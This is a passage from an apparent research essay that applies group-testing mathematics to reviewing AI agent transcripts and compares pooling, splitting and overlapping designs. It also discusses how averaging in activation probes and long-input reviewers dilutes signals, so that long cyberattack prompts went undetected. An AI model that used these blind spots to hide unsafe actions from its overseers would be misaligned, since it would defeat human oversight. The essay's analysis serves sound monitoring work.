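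Two simulations suggest even larger savings. *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski, 2026) replayed commits to the Firefox browser, about 0.5% of which had made it slower. Running the full set of performance tests on every commit would take 12.6 million test runs. Testing commits in fixed-size batches, with a second stage that tests every commit in a failing batch, would take about 199,000 runs, or 98% fewer. At this prevalence, the largest saving under Dorfman's formula is about 86%. Batching saves more here largely because a failing batch also shows which tests failed, so the second stage repeats only the relevant ones.

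Mozilla, which develops Firefox, already combines batching with partial test suites. In the simulation, this approach took about 387,000 test runs. A design that used a model's estimate of each commit's risk to decide when to test a batch needed 32.4% fewer runs and did not increase the average time to find the commit that caused a failure.

The other simulation, in *Contrasting Test Selection, Prioritization, and Batch Testing at Scale* by Fallahzadeh, Rigby and Adams, used 285 million test results from Google Chrome and three other datasets. Batching cut test execution time by up to 98% and the number of machines needed by up to 88%. It helped least in a project where a typical build overlapped with only one other, because there was rarely a queue to batch. An overseer who has to approve each action before an agent continues would have the same problem.

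Fallahzadeh and colleagues also report that batching missed no failures, whereas running only selected tests missed up to 55%. But they had no results from actual batches, so they assumed that any test that fails on one change also fails on a batch containing that change. The simulation therefore can't show whether batching hides faults.

Once a batch fails, knowing which items are more likely to be at fault can shorten the search for the culprit. *BISCEPTER* (2026) found that the most recent 0.69% of commits had introduced half of the bugs in three large systems. Starting the bisection closer to those commits reduced the number of steps by about 26% on average.

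Joint execution can also test many explanations for one failure. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) looks for the causes of intermittent crashes by temporarily correcting several suspicious events in a single run of the program. If the program still crashes, that one run has ruled out all of those events as the root cause. An overseer might similarly remove several suspicious passages from an agent's instructions and run it again. Because agents can behave differently from one run to the next, this would probably take several runs per question.

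### What joint execution can do for a human reviewer

In continuous integration, pooling changes saves machine time but leaves the human workload about the same. When tests are automatic, nobody has to read a change that passes, whether the system tests it alone or in a batch.

Joint execution would save a reviewer's time if a person took part in the test itself. For example, a security specialist could spend a day attacking one program containing 32 changes written by AI agents, instead of 32 versions with one change each. This is perhaps the closest human equivalent of testing mixed blood, because the time needed would depend little on the number of changes. But it only works for outputs that can run together, such as code, whereas most of the 10,000 transcripts record actions that agents have already taken.

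Joint execution also detects only what the tests check. In one design that Sayedsalehi and colleagues simulated, running only some of the tests on each batch reduced the number of test runs by about a third. But the longest time to find a culprit rose from 10.5 hours to 27.5, because a batch could pass when the test that would have failed was not run.

Even a full test suite may not cover safety. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) examined three programs that the model Kimi-2.6 had written to reassemble fragmented network data. All three passed every public test, but 8 of 9 attacks succeeded against two of the programs and 6 of 7 against the third. The tests checked whether the programs reassembled data correctly but not whether they rejected overlapping fragments, and the attackers exploited this omission. Attacks on web software written by another model, MiniMax-2.5, succeeded 25% of the time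 when it had written the code without tests and 42% when it had used test results to improve it.

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller gap between working code and secure code. Claude Code, a coding agent, attempted each of 48 tasks five times and was asked to verify that its code worked as specified. The code worked in 94.2% of attempts but was secure in only 87.1%, and on six tasks it was insecure every time. A batch of such changes could pass all its functional tests and still contain several vulnerabilities.

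Changes that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. In *BulkPR-Bench*, Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026) built queues of proposed code changes, some of which conflict in ways that the public tests do not reveal. A system that considers the changes one by one can pass every public test and still merge a combination that fails hidden safety checks. It can also reject changes that work only as a set. Joint tests could catch the dangerous combinations if they covered the right behavior, but a second stage that tested each change alone might then find nothing wrong. Reading the queue as a whole instead is difficult. The six language models that Xiong and colleagues tested handled an entire queue correctly in only 8 of 324 runs.

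## Finding the unsafe item: splitting, overlapping pools and counts

When a reviewer flags a pool of 32 transcripts, two-stage pooling requires reviewing each one individually, even though probably only one is unsafe. In the running example, this second stage takes about 315 of the 628 queries. A company can find the unsafe transcripts with fewer queries by splitting flagged pools or putting each transcript in several pools from the start. The calculations below still assume that every answer is correct.

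### Halving a flagged pool

In binary splitting, the reviewer judges half of a flagged pool, then half of whichever part must contain an unsafe item, and repeats this until one item is left. Suppose the pool holds transcripts 1 to 32 and number 11 is unsafe.

| Query | Transcripts judged | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | yes | 1–16 contain an unsafe transcript, 17–32 are unsettled |
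| 2 | 1–8 | no | 1–8 are clean, so 9–16 contain an unsafe transcript |
| 3 | 9–12 | yes | 9–12 contain an unsafe transcript, 13–16 are unsettled |
| 4 | 9–10 | no | 9 and 10 are clean, so 11 or 12 is unsafe, or both |
| 5 | 11 | yes | 11 is unsafe, 12 is unsettled |

As with a flagged pair, if the answer for one half is "no", the other half must contain an unsafe transcript, but if the answer is "yes", the other half may or may not contain one.

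After five queries, the reviewer knows that transcripts 1 to 10 are clean and 11 is unsafe, but knows nothing about 12 to 32. If 0.1% of transcripts are unsafe, those 21 have about a 2% chance of containing another one. One more pooled query will therefore nearly always clear them, for a total of six queries instead of 32.

Another method, which Aldridge and colleagues attribute to Sterrett (1957), relies mostly on single reviews. The reviewer judges the items of a flagged pool one at a time until one is found unsafe, then asks a single question about all the rest. With one unsafe transcript in a pool of 32, this takes about 17 queries on average.

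### Hwang's generalized binary splitting

With halving, doubling the size of a pool adds only one query to the search, so pools can be much larger than the 32 items that suit two-stage pooling.

Aldridge analyzed an algorithm that takes pools of m items from a queue, halves each flagged pool until it finds one unsafe item, and returns the unsettled items to the queue. A pool contains an unsafe item with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, so the reviewer judges 1/(1 − (1 − p)ᵐ) pools, on average, to find one to split. If m is a power of two, the search then takes log₂ m queries. Aldridge's formula for the average cost therefore simplifies to

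log₂ m + 1/(1 − (1 − p)ᵐ)

queries per unsafe item. At a prevalence of 0.1%, pools of 32 take 5 + 31.7 queries per unsafe transcript, or about 367 for ten. Pools of 512 take 9 + 2.5, or about 115 for ten.

Hwang's generalized binary splitting, published in 1972, also sets the pool size. Let n be the number of unsettled items and d the number of unsafe items still to find.

1. If d is zero, stop. If n is at most 2d − 2, judge the remaining items singly and stop.
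2. Otherwise, divide n − d + 1 by d and round down to a power of two. Judge a pool of that size.
3. If the pool is clean, remove its items and return to step 1.
4. If the pool is positive, halve it until one unsafe item is found. Remove that item and every item cleared along the way, put the others back, reduce d by one and return to step 1.

In the example, 9,991 divided by 10 is 999.1, so the first pool has 512 transcripts. About 60% of such pools are clean, so each answer gives about 0.97 bits of information, compared with 0.2 bits for a pool of 32.

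For d positives among n items, the algorithm takes about log₂(n/d) queries per positive, plus a small constant. In the example, log₂(n/d) is almost exactly 10. If the reviewer always uses pools of 512, each unsafe transcript takes one query to test its pool and nine to find it by halving, or 100 queries for all ten. Clean pools add at most 20, for a maximum of 120.

Goodrich and Hirschberg (2006) report in *Efficient Parallel Algorithms for Dead Sensor Diagnosis and Multiple Access Channels* that Hwang's algorithm never exceeds the information-theoretic lower bound by more than d − 1 queries. The bound in the example is 112, so the algorithm needs at most 121. On average, splitting pools of 512 takes about 115 queries, compared with a bound of 114. (The figure of 115 assumes that the company pools all 10,000 transcripts. Aldridge's version checks the last few hundred items one at a time,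 which makes no difference in an infinitely large collection.) A cleverer design could therefore save almost no queries if answers are limited to yes or no.

A company with no idea how many transcripts are unsafe can start with the whole collection, keep halving it until it finds an unsafe one, and repeat with the rest. This takes at most 151 queries in the example. Most of the extra queries go to pools so large that the answer is almost certainly "yes".

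Splitting large pools saves queries but requires more reading, because the same transcripts reappear in new pools. With pools of 512, reviewers would see about 17,900 transcripts over the 115 queries, counting repeats, compared with about 10,300 under two-stage pooling. Reading one pool of 512 in full would take 68 hours at eight minutes per transcript. Hwang's algorithm therefore best suits questions that take about the same effort for any pool size, such as whether a batch of code changes passes its tests.

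### Overlapping pools

With binary splitting, reviewers have to wait for one answer before they know what to judge next. Non-adaptive designs avoid this wait by using overlapping pools. Mathematicians describe such a design with a pooling matrix, which has a row for each pool and a column for each item. An entry is 1 if the item belongs to the pool and 0 otherwise.

The simplest way to interpret the answers is to clear every item that appears in at least one clean pool and treat the rest as unsafe. Researchers call this rule COMP, short for combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit. If all the answers are correct, COMP never clears an unsafe item, but it may treat some safe items as unsafe. One mistaken "no" clears an unsafe item even if all its other pools were flagged.

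For example, one can make overlapping pools by arranging 16 transcripts in a four-by-four grid and treating each row and each column as a pool.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Row 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Row 4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

If only transcript 7 is unsafe, reviewers flag row 2 and column 3 and pass the other six pools. Every other transcript is in at least one pool that passed, so eight queries in one round are enough to classify all 16.

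Now suppose that 7 and 12 are both unsafe. Reviewers flag rows 2 and 3 and columns 3 and 4, so 7, 8, 11 and 12 could each be unsafe. The answers would be the same if 8 and 11 were the unsafe pair, or if any three of the four were unsafe, or all four. Someone has to judge the four transcripts one at a time or add more pools.

Two unsafe transcripts in the same row don't cause this problem. If 7 and 8 are unsafe, reviewers flag row 2 and columns 3 and 4, which leaves only 7 and 8 as possibly unsafe. Each is the only remaining candidate in its column, so it must be unsafe. A decoding method called definite defectives (DD) applies this rule after the COMP eliminations and treats any item it cannot prove unsafe as clean. It can therefore miss an unsafe item, but it never labels a clean one unsafe.

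Adding diagonal pools resolves the ambiguity that arises when transcripts 7 and 12 are both unsafe. Each diagonal runs down and to the right and continues from column 1 when it passes the edge, so one of them contains 2, 7, 12 and 13. Transcripts 8 and 11 are on other diagonals, both clean, so COMP now clears them. The design has 12 pools, and each transcript is in three of them.

This works for any two unsafe transcripts because no two transcripts share more than one pool. Each unsafe transcript can contaminate at most one of a clean transcript's three pools, so two unsafe ones leave it with at least one clean pool. A matrix is d-disjunct if, whichever d items are unsafe, every clean item appears in at least one clean pool, so this matrix is 2-disjunct. With a d-disjunct matrix, COMP classifies every item correctly as long as no more than d are unsafe.

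For 10,000 transcripts, a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns has 200 pools of 100. If ten unsafe transcripts are placed at random, about 91 transcripts remain suspect on average, including the ten unsafe ones. Reviewing each suspect individually brings the total to about 291 queries, less than half of what two-stage pooling uses. Adding 100 diagonal pools raises the total slightly, to about 316, but leaves only about 16 suspects, so the first round is almost sufficient by itself.

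### What certainty costs in one round

To guarantee finding any ten unsafe transcripts among 10,000, a company needs a design that can tell every possible set of ten apart. Aldridge and colleagues give a formula for how many random pools are enough for a d-disjunct matrix to exist, which is about 2,600 in this example. An adaptive design gives the same guarantee with 120 queries.

The number falls sharply if the company accepts a small chance of error. Suppose it puts each transcript in each pool with probability 1/10, so that a pool holds about 1,000 transcripts. About 35% of the pools are then clean, and each clean pool clears about a tenth of the collection. With 250 pools, COMP fails to clear about 1.4 clean transcripts on average. With 390, the chance that it fails to clear at least one is below 1%.

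Aldridge (2012) explains in *Adaptive Group Testing as Channel Coding with Feedback* that finding d positives among n items with certainty takes on the order of d log n queries with an adaptive design, but at least on the order of d² log n / log d with a non-adaptive (one-round) design. If a small probability of error is acceptable, both kinds of design obey the same lower bound, so adaptivity might not save much. Later work surveyed by Aldridge and colleagues showed that in that case, for very large collections, the best one-round designs match the adaptive limit if the number of positives grows no faster than about n to the power 0.409. Ten positives among 10,000 items is n to the power 0.25, well within that range, although the result does not show how close a one-round design can get to the limit with only 10,000 items.

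One-round designs can even imitate splitting. Price and Scarlett (2020) fix pools in advance for groups of items that shrink geometrically, as in Hwang's algorithm. A computer then works through the answers from the largest groups to the smallest, keeping a list of groups that might still contain a positive. This method has a high probability of classifying every item correctly, and the number of pools it needs is proportional to d log n.

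But one-round designs can fail badly if the company underestimates the number of unsafe transcripts. Suppose it prepares 390 pools expecting ten unsafe transcripts, but there are 30. Only about 4% of the pools are then clean, and COMP fails to clear roughly 1,900 clean transcripts. Splitting pools of 512 would still find all 30, in at most about 320 queries.

### Rounds against queries

Each round takes time, and an agent that has done something unsafe may keep working until someone finds its transcript. If the company divides the collection into 20 pools of up to 512 and has different reviewers judge them in parallel, finding an unsafe transcript takes ten rounds. The search takes longer if two unsafe transcripts share a pool, which is likely with ten of them and 20 pools. At one round a day, this search would take at least two working weeks, while two-stage pooling would take two days.

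The table compares the designs for the running example. The figures are calculated averages that assume reviewers make no errors. The last column counts a transcript each time it appears in a pool or is reviewed on its own.

| Design | Rounds to find the unsafe transcripts | Queries | Transcripts to read, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools of 32, then single review | 2 | 628 | 10,300 |
| Pools of 32, then halving | at least 6 | 367 | 10,500 |
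| Pools of 512, then halving | at least 10 | 115 | 17,900 |
| Grid of 100 × 100, then single review | 2 | 291 | 20,100 |
| 165 random pools of about 1,000, then single review | 2 | 204 | 165,000 |
| 390 random pools of about 1,000 | 1 | 390 | 390,000 |

The two halving designs use the fewest queries when reviewers work through a queue. Judging all the first pools in parallel adds about five queries.

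With overlapping pools, a second round saves many queries. After 165 random pools, COMP leaves about 39 suspects, and reviewing them singly classifies every transcript with certainty in 204 queries total. A single round takes nearly twice as many and still leaves a small chance of error. Further rounds save less. According to Aldridge and colleagues, four rounds are enough to reach the lower bound with certainty in very large collections, and two are enough if a small error probability is acceptable.

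For human readers, the last column probably matters more than the number of queries. With half-minute summaries and the same overhead as before, the grid would take about 189 hours, compared with 146 for two-stage pooling, even though the grid uses fewer than half as many queries. The 390 random pools would take well over 3,000 hours, about twice as long as reading every transcript one at a time. Heavily overlapping pools only make sense if a question about 1,000 transcripts takes little more work than a question about one.

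A company can also shorten a search without extra reading by using fixed pools instead of halving. It numbers the 32 transcripts of a flagged pool from 0 to 31 and writes each number with five binary digits. For each digit, it makes one pool of the transcripts with a 1 in that place and another of those with a 0. Reviewers can judge the resulting ten pools of 16 at the same time. If the flagged pool contains one unsafe transcript, they flag exactly one pool in each pair, and those pools give the five digits of its number. If it contains two, their numbers differ in at least one digit, so reviewers flag both pools in that pair and know they have to look further.

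Aldridge and colleagues describe SAFFRON, a larger scheme built on this idea. The method usually finishes in two rounds on the example's flagged pools of 32 and takes about 415 queries in total. Reviewers would read about 11,600 transcripts, only 13% more than with two-stage pooling.

The company can also act before the search ends, for example by suspending every agent whose transcript is in a flagged pool. After the first round, this would suspend about 3% of the agents with pools of 32 and about 40% with pools of 512. Small pools are therefore better for containing harm quickly, though they use more queries.

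### Counting the unsafe items

So far, the reviewer has only said whether a pool contains something unsafe. In quantitative group testing, the reviewer reports the number of positives in the pool, which removes much of the uncertainty left by halving. If the reviewer counts one unsafe transcript in a pool of 32 and finds it in the first half, the second half must be clean. If the reviewer counts two and finds only one in the first half, the other must be in the second half.

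With ten unsafe transcripts, a count can be any whole number from 0 to 10, so it gives at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits of information. Any design that always finds all ten therefore needs at least 33 counts, compared with 112 yes-or-no answers. But a reviewer would rarely learn that much from one count, because the values are not equally likely.

Aldridge and colleagues put the optimal number of counts for one-round designs at about 2d log(n/d) / log d in large, sparse collections. The formula gives 60 in the example, though ten positives are too few for it to be reliable. The factor of two arises because counts from pools fixed in advance tend to stay close to their average and carry only about half of the possible information. The lower bound for adaptive designs is half as large, but nobody has proved that an adaptive design can beat the best one-round design.

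These savings again depend on very large pools, because a count adds little to a yes-or-no flag when a pool nearly always contains zero or one unsafe transcript. Counting also takes more work than flagging, because the reviewer must read the whole pool instead of stopping at the first unsafe transcript.

A reviewer could also report how serious the worst transcript in the pool is. Mathematicians call this tropical group testing. An answer of "minor" rules out anything severe in the pool, so an overseer can concentrate on the pools with the worst answers. Repeated splitting can then find the most serious transcript first. A natural extension of COMP gives each item the mildest level reported for any of its pools. In the design that Aldridge and colleagues discuss, this takes about as many pools as ordinary COMP.

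### Pointing to the unsafe item

A person who has just read an unsafe transcript usually knows which one it was. If they point it out, the pool may not need to be split, and in theory this saves far more queries than counting the unsafe transcripts does.

The closest theory comes from computer networks. Goodrich and Hirschberg study devices that share a communication channel. If one device transmits, the others learn which one it was, but if two or more transmit at once, the others learn only that there was a collision. A test therefore has three possible results: no positives, one identified positive, or at least two unidentified positives.

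Their algorithm randomly divides the items into about 0.8 pools per expected positive, or eight pools of 1,250 transcripts in the example. It splits every pool with at least two positives into two parts and tests the first. If that part also has at least two, the algorithm splits it again and sets the second part aside for later. On average, this takes fewer than 2.054 tests per positive, or about 21 for ten unsafe transcripts. If each test gives an exact count, a similar method takes fewer than 1.9 tests per positive.

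These averages do not depend on the number of clean items, because a name removes the need to search further. Without names, a three-way answer carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, so finding the ten transcripts would take at least 70 queries on average.

Human reviewers could use pointing with much smaller pools. A reviewer could read through a pool of 32 until they find an unsafe transcript, name it, and then answer a second question about the unread transcripts. The running example would then take about 323 queries, and nobody would need to judge the 32 transcripts of a flagged pool again.

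How much time this saves depends on what the reviewer reads. If they read every transcript in full, pointing reduces the total only from about 1,396 hours to 1,344, because the second stage was a small part of the work. If they read half-minute summaries and then check each named transcript in full, the total falls from 146 hours to about 96. Pointing is therefore most useful when a quick first look is enough to identify a suspicious transcript.

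Goodrich and Hirschberg's results do not cover a reviewer who names one of several unsafe transcripts in a pool. They also depend on the name always being right, and there appear to be no measurements of how often reviewers of pooled AI transcripts would name the right one. If a reviewer flags a pool and names a transcript that turns out to be clean, the company can't tell whether the flag was a false alarm or the unsafe transcript is among the other 31. It would then have to go back to splitting the pool or judging the rest one at a time.

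## Dilution: how one unsafe item gets lost in a pool

All the query counts so far assume that reviewers flag every pool containing an unsafe transcript. But pooling can hide an unsafe transcript, much as it can dilute an infected blood sample until a test misses it. A summary of the pool may leave out the important detail, or a single score for the whole pool may average out the unsafe transcript's effect.

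### One positive swab in eight

When a laboratory mixes equal amounts of eight swab samples and only one contains virus, the mixture has an eighth of that sample's viral concentration. PCR, the standard coronavirus test, roughly doubles the genetic material each cycle until there is enough to detect. An eightfold dilution therefore adds about three cycles, and a 32-fold dilution adds about five. If the laboratory counts anything above 37 cycles as negative, a pool of eight will still test positive when the infected sample takes 25 cycles by itself, but not when it takes 35.

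Nambiar, Pan and colleagues (2024) put the shift at 2.9 cycles for Israeli data from pools of five and eight, and recommend raising the cut-off for pooled tests by the same amount (*Semi-quantitative group testing for efficient and accurate qPCR screening of pathogens*).

Burtniak, Hedley and colleagues (2023), in *Dorfman pooling enhances SARS-CoV-2 large-scale community testing efficiency*, measured how many positives a laboratory misses when it pools samples. Each pool contained exactly one positive sample. The test detected 46 of 47 pools of eight, 31 of 37 pools of 16 and 31 of 38 pools of 32. Every miss involved a weak positive, meaning a sample that needed more than 30 cycles to detect when tested alone. The test found 92% of these weak positives in pools of eight, 40% in pools of 16 and 30% in pools of 32.

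The overall sensitivity of 82% for pools of 32 therefore depends on how many of the positives were weak. This may be one reason laboratories disagree about dilution. *Correlation Improves Group Testing* (2021) cites evidence that pools of up to about 30 lose no sensitivity, but also a study in which sensitivity fell steadily across pools of 5, 10 and 50. A company could likewise be misled if it tested pooled review on blatant break-ins, saw no dilution, and then relied on it to find subtle ones.

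### Why dilution calls for smaller pools

Hwang (1976), in *Group Testing with a Dilution Effect*, gave the first mathematical model of the problem. It has a dilution parameter, written here as δ, that runs from 0 to 1. For prevalence p and pool size k, the probability of flagging a positive pool is

p / (1 − (1 − p)ᵐ), where m is k to the power δ.

If δ is 0, the test never misses a positive pool, as in Dorfman's original scheme. If δ is 1, the sensitivity is the chance that one item drawn at random from a positive pool is positive, as if the laboratory had tested that item and ignored the rest. Still with δ at 1, when positives are rare, the sensitivity is close to 1/m, so it falls as pools get larger.

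*Pooled testing of traced contacts under superspreading dynamics* estimates δ at 0.0455 from one set of coronavirus data, and notes that other studies found even weaker dilution. With this value, pools of 32 would have a sensitivity of about 85% in the running example.

Nambiar and colleagues found that Hwang's formula fits real measurements poorly. Burtniak and colleagues' results show a similar mismatch. A δ of about 0.06 fits their pools of 32, but it implies a sensitivity of 88% for pools of eight, where they measured 98%. A real test has a detection limit, so sensitivity can stay high for small pools and then drop quickly as pools get larger.

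The formula is still useful for seeing how dilution changes the best pool size. Hwang added a cost for each missed positive. Suppose that missing an unsafe transcript is as bad as spending 1,000 extra queries. A company willing to review all 10,000 transcripts singly must value a detection at least this highly, because it would spend 1,000 queries on each unsafe transcript it found. If S is the sensitivity for a pool of k, the expected cost per transcript is

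1/k + S(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) + 1,000p(1 − S).

The first two terms are the queries for two-stage pooling, and the last is the penalty for misses. Without dilution, the last term is zero and the best pool size is 32. Larger pools still need fewer first-stage queries when there is dilution, but they miss more unsafe transcripts, so the best size is below 32.

| Dilution (δ) | Best pool size | Queries for 10,000 transcripts | Unsafe transcripts found, out of 10 | Found if pools stay at 32 |
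|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 628 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.0455 | 18 | 712 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 926 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 1,476 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

These are calculated averages that assume the second stage makes no errors. A company that kept pools of 32 when δ was 0.2 would miss half the unsafe transcripts. But its query count would fall from 628 to about 470, because a missed pool needs no second stage, so dilution would look like an improvement if the company tracked only queries.

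Lin, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Group Testing Enables Asymptomatic Screening for COVID-19 Mitigation*, reached a similar conclusion with a more realistic model of viral loads. Their best pool sizes ranged from 10 to 35, smaller than models without dilution often give.

### When clean items make no difference

In another model, which Aldridge attributes to Atia and Saligrama, each positive item in a pool independently fails to register with probability u. The reviewer misses the pool only if all its positives fail to register, so a pool with d positives goes unnoticed with probability uᵈ, however many clean items it contains.

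Daon, Huppert and Obolski (2021), in *An accurate model for SARS-CoV-2 pooled RT-PCR test errors*, found support for this in data from a study that retested every member of its pools. The pooled test missed 24 of the 66 pools with one positive member (36%), but only 5 of the 62 with two or more (8%). If u is 0.36, the model predicts that the test will miss 13% of pools with two positives and fewer of those with more, which is roughly consistent with the observed 8%. The usual assumption that sensitivity is the same for one positive as for five does not fit these data.

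Pooling saves the most queries when positives are rare, but rare positives seldom share a pool, where they would make each other easier to detect. With random pools of 32, an unsafe transcript in the running example has only about a 3% chance of sharing its pool with another unsafe one. Daon and colleagues therefore advise caution about pooling in populations with few infections.

In *Group Testing in the High Dilution Regime*, Arpino, Grometto and Bandeira (2021) studied one-round designs that put items in pools at random. They found that with this kind of dilution, pools should get larger as u increases, because a larger pool contains more positives and only one of them has to register. In the running example, their formula gives pools of about 693 transcripts without dilution and 1,386 if u is one half.

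*Bayesian group testing with dilution effects* assumes that positives become harder to detect as a pool grows and easier to detect as their number rises. To find out which effect is stronger, a company could place known unsafe transcripts in pools of different sizes, much as Burtniak and colleagues did with swabs. If reviewers flag them equally often in pools of 4 and 32, the company has no reason to use smaller pools.

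### Averaging scores or taking the maximum

An automated monitor can score each item and then combine the scores into one for the whole pool. How it combines them can matter more than the size of the pool.

Suppose the scores of clean items are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unsafe items score 4 higher on average, with the same spread. A pool contains 15 clean items and one unsafe one, all scored independently, and the company is willing to flag 5% of clean pools by mistake.

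If the monitor takes the average, the unsafe item raises the pool's expected score by 4/16, or 0.25. Averaging 16 independent scores also reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√16, or 0.25. The expected scores of clean and unsafe pools therefore differ by one standard deviation, compared with four for single items. To flag only 5% of clean pools, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above their mean. That is 0.645 standard deviations above the mean for unsafe pools, so the monitor flags about 26% of them.

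If the monitor takes the maximum score, a clean pool passes only when all 16 scores are below the threshold t. This has probability Φ(t)¹⁶, where Φ(t) is the chance that one clean score is below t. Setting this equal to 0.95 gives t = 2.73. The monitor misses the unsafe pool only if the unsafe item scores below 2.73 (a probability of about 10%) and all 15 clean items do too (about 95%). It therefore detects about 90% of unsafe pools, with the same rate of false alarms.

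| Items in pool | Detected by the average | Detected by the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 4 | 64% | 96% |
| 16 | 26% | 90% |
| 32 | 17% | 86% |
| 100 | 11% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 57% |

Averaging shrinks the gap in proportion to 1/√k. With the maximum, the unsafe item keeps its full score, and the only drawback of a larger pool is that more clean items could score high by chance. The threshold rises slowly to compensate, from 1.64 for one item to 2.73 for 16 and 3.88 for 1,000.

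If a company forgot to raise the threshold from the single-item value of 1.645, using the maximum score would produce false alarms on 56% of clean pools of 16. The thresholds in this calculation also depend on scores being normally distributed, and they would need to be higher if clean items occasionally got very high scores.

The maximum performs better here because all the evidence is in one item. If each of the 16 items instead scored one standard deviation above normal, the average would detect about 99% of such pools and the maximum only about 50%.

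### Pooling images inside a neural network

The comparison between averages and maxima also has some experimental support. In *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*, Liang and Zou (2020) applied group testing to image moderation, with a neural network as the reviewer. The network had to find the 0.1% of 48,800 images that contained a firearm. When it tested every image separately, it found them all, with a false-positive rate of 0.18%.

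The simplest design averaged the images pixel by pixel, like stacking transparent photographs, and used the network to detect whether the blend contained a firearm. Even after training on such blends, the network found only 92% of the firearms in blends of two images and 64% in blends of four.

The other two designs merged the images inside the network. The early layers processed each image separately and turned it into a list of features. The system then kept the highest value of each feature across the images, and the remaining layers processed the combined list. One design merged all the images at once, and the other merged them gradually, in pairs. Both found every firearm in pools of up to 16 images.

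The high sensitivity came with many false alarms at the pool stage. With two-stage testing, pools of 16 and gradual merging, the second stage took 12,576 tests, so the network must have flagged 786 pools. At most about 50 could have contained a firearm, which means it flagged roughly a quarter of the clean pools. Splitting flagged pools into smaller ones reduced this waste and worked best, cutting computation by 73% compared with testing each image separately. The number of tests fell further, by 86%, but the early layers still had to process every image, much as a reviewer may still have to read part of every transcript. The final false-positive rate was 0.02% because the system flagged an image only after several positive tests.

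The test set had only about 50 firearm images, so the 100% figure is less certain than it looks. A system that found 94% of firearms would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding all 50. Liang and Zou also removed ambiguous categories, such as holsters and military uniforms, which probably made the task easier. They left text for future work.

### Probes that average over a long prompt

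More recent evidence comes from activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. A probe computes a score for each token and combines these into a single score for the whole prompt. Each token is like an item in a pool, so a long prompt is like a very large pool.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They tested them on long prompts that combined a harmful request with code from public repositories. Harmless prompts made in a similar way had an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. In an average taken over every token in a prompt that long, a 900-token request would carry about 0.1% of the weight.

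| How the probe combined token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum, with a probe trained to use attention | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum, in training and use | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
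| Highest rolling average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The plain average missed nearly all the long attacks. A learned weighted average can in principle give more weight to suspicious tokens, but this one was trained without long prompts and also missed most of the long attacks. Taking the maximum solved this problem but often raised false alarms. This is to be expected when the threshold is set on short prompts, since a long prompt contains many more tokens that might score high by chance.

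Kramár and colleagues chose the probe in the last row for further experiments. It computes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. A stray high-scoring token has less influence than it would if the probe simply took the highest token score, while a harmful passage longer than ten tokens can fill a whole window, so that harmless tokens don't dilute its score. The research informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues caution that some of their results have large error bars and that they could not identify one best design.

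*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes another production system that combines scores in a similar way. Its probe averages scores over a sliding window, so it raises an alarm only when several consecutive tokens look harmful. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that the probe combines the windows with a softmax, a compromise between an average and a maximum in which high scores count for much more than low ones.

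Taking the maximum is not always better. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared ways of reading truthfulness and sentiment from a model's internal state. Taking the maximum over tokens did worse than reading only the last token in all six comparisons. But the probe had been fitted to last tokens, so the result mainly shows that such a probe does not transfer well to other positions. Plain averages did slightly better than the last token for sentiment, which would make sense if sentiment is spread throughout a review, but the differences were not statistically significant.

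Learned weights can also fail when positives are rare. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention probes did consistently worse than a plain average when one class had many more training examples than the other. Balancing the classes helped substantially. With few unsafe examples, a probe has little data for learning which tokens to weight heavily. A company training a monitor on its own logs may have the same problem.

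### Harmful sentences in a long text

A language model that reads a pool directly can still miss unsafe items, even though it does not use a fixed averaging rule. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, using hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences into a numbered list and asked a model to give the numbers of the harmful ones. To isolate dilution, they held the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200.

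As the lists grew, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences, and a larger share of the sentences they flagged were harmless. The number they flagged still stayed close to the true number of harmful sentences, so they could apparently estimate how many a list contained without being able to tell which ones they were. Even if such a model judged a pool correctly, a company could not rely on it to identify the unsafe transcript.

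In a separate test, Ghorbanpour and Fraser varied the position of the harmful sentences and found that the models detected them best near the beginning of the list. Explicit harm was also easier to detect than implicit harm, just as strong positives are easier to detect in a pool than weak ones.

These experiments used three small open models with seven or eight billion parameters, far less capable than current systems. Harmful sentences also made up at least 5% of each list in the dilution test, 50 times the share in the running example. The results show that dilution can occur even when the text is intact, but not how severe it would be for a current model or a human reviewer, whose attention may lapse for other reasons.

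### Lost details and thinly spread harm

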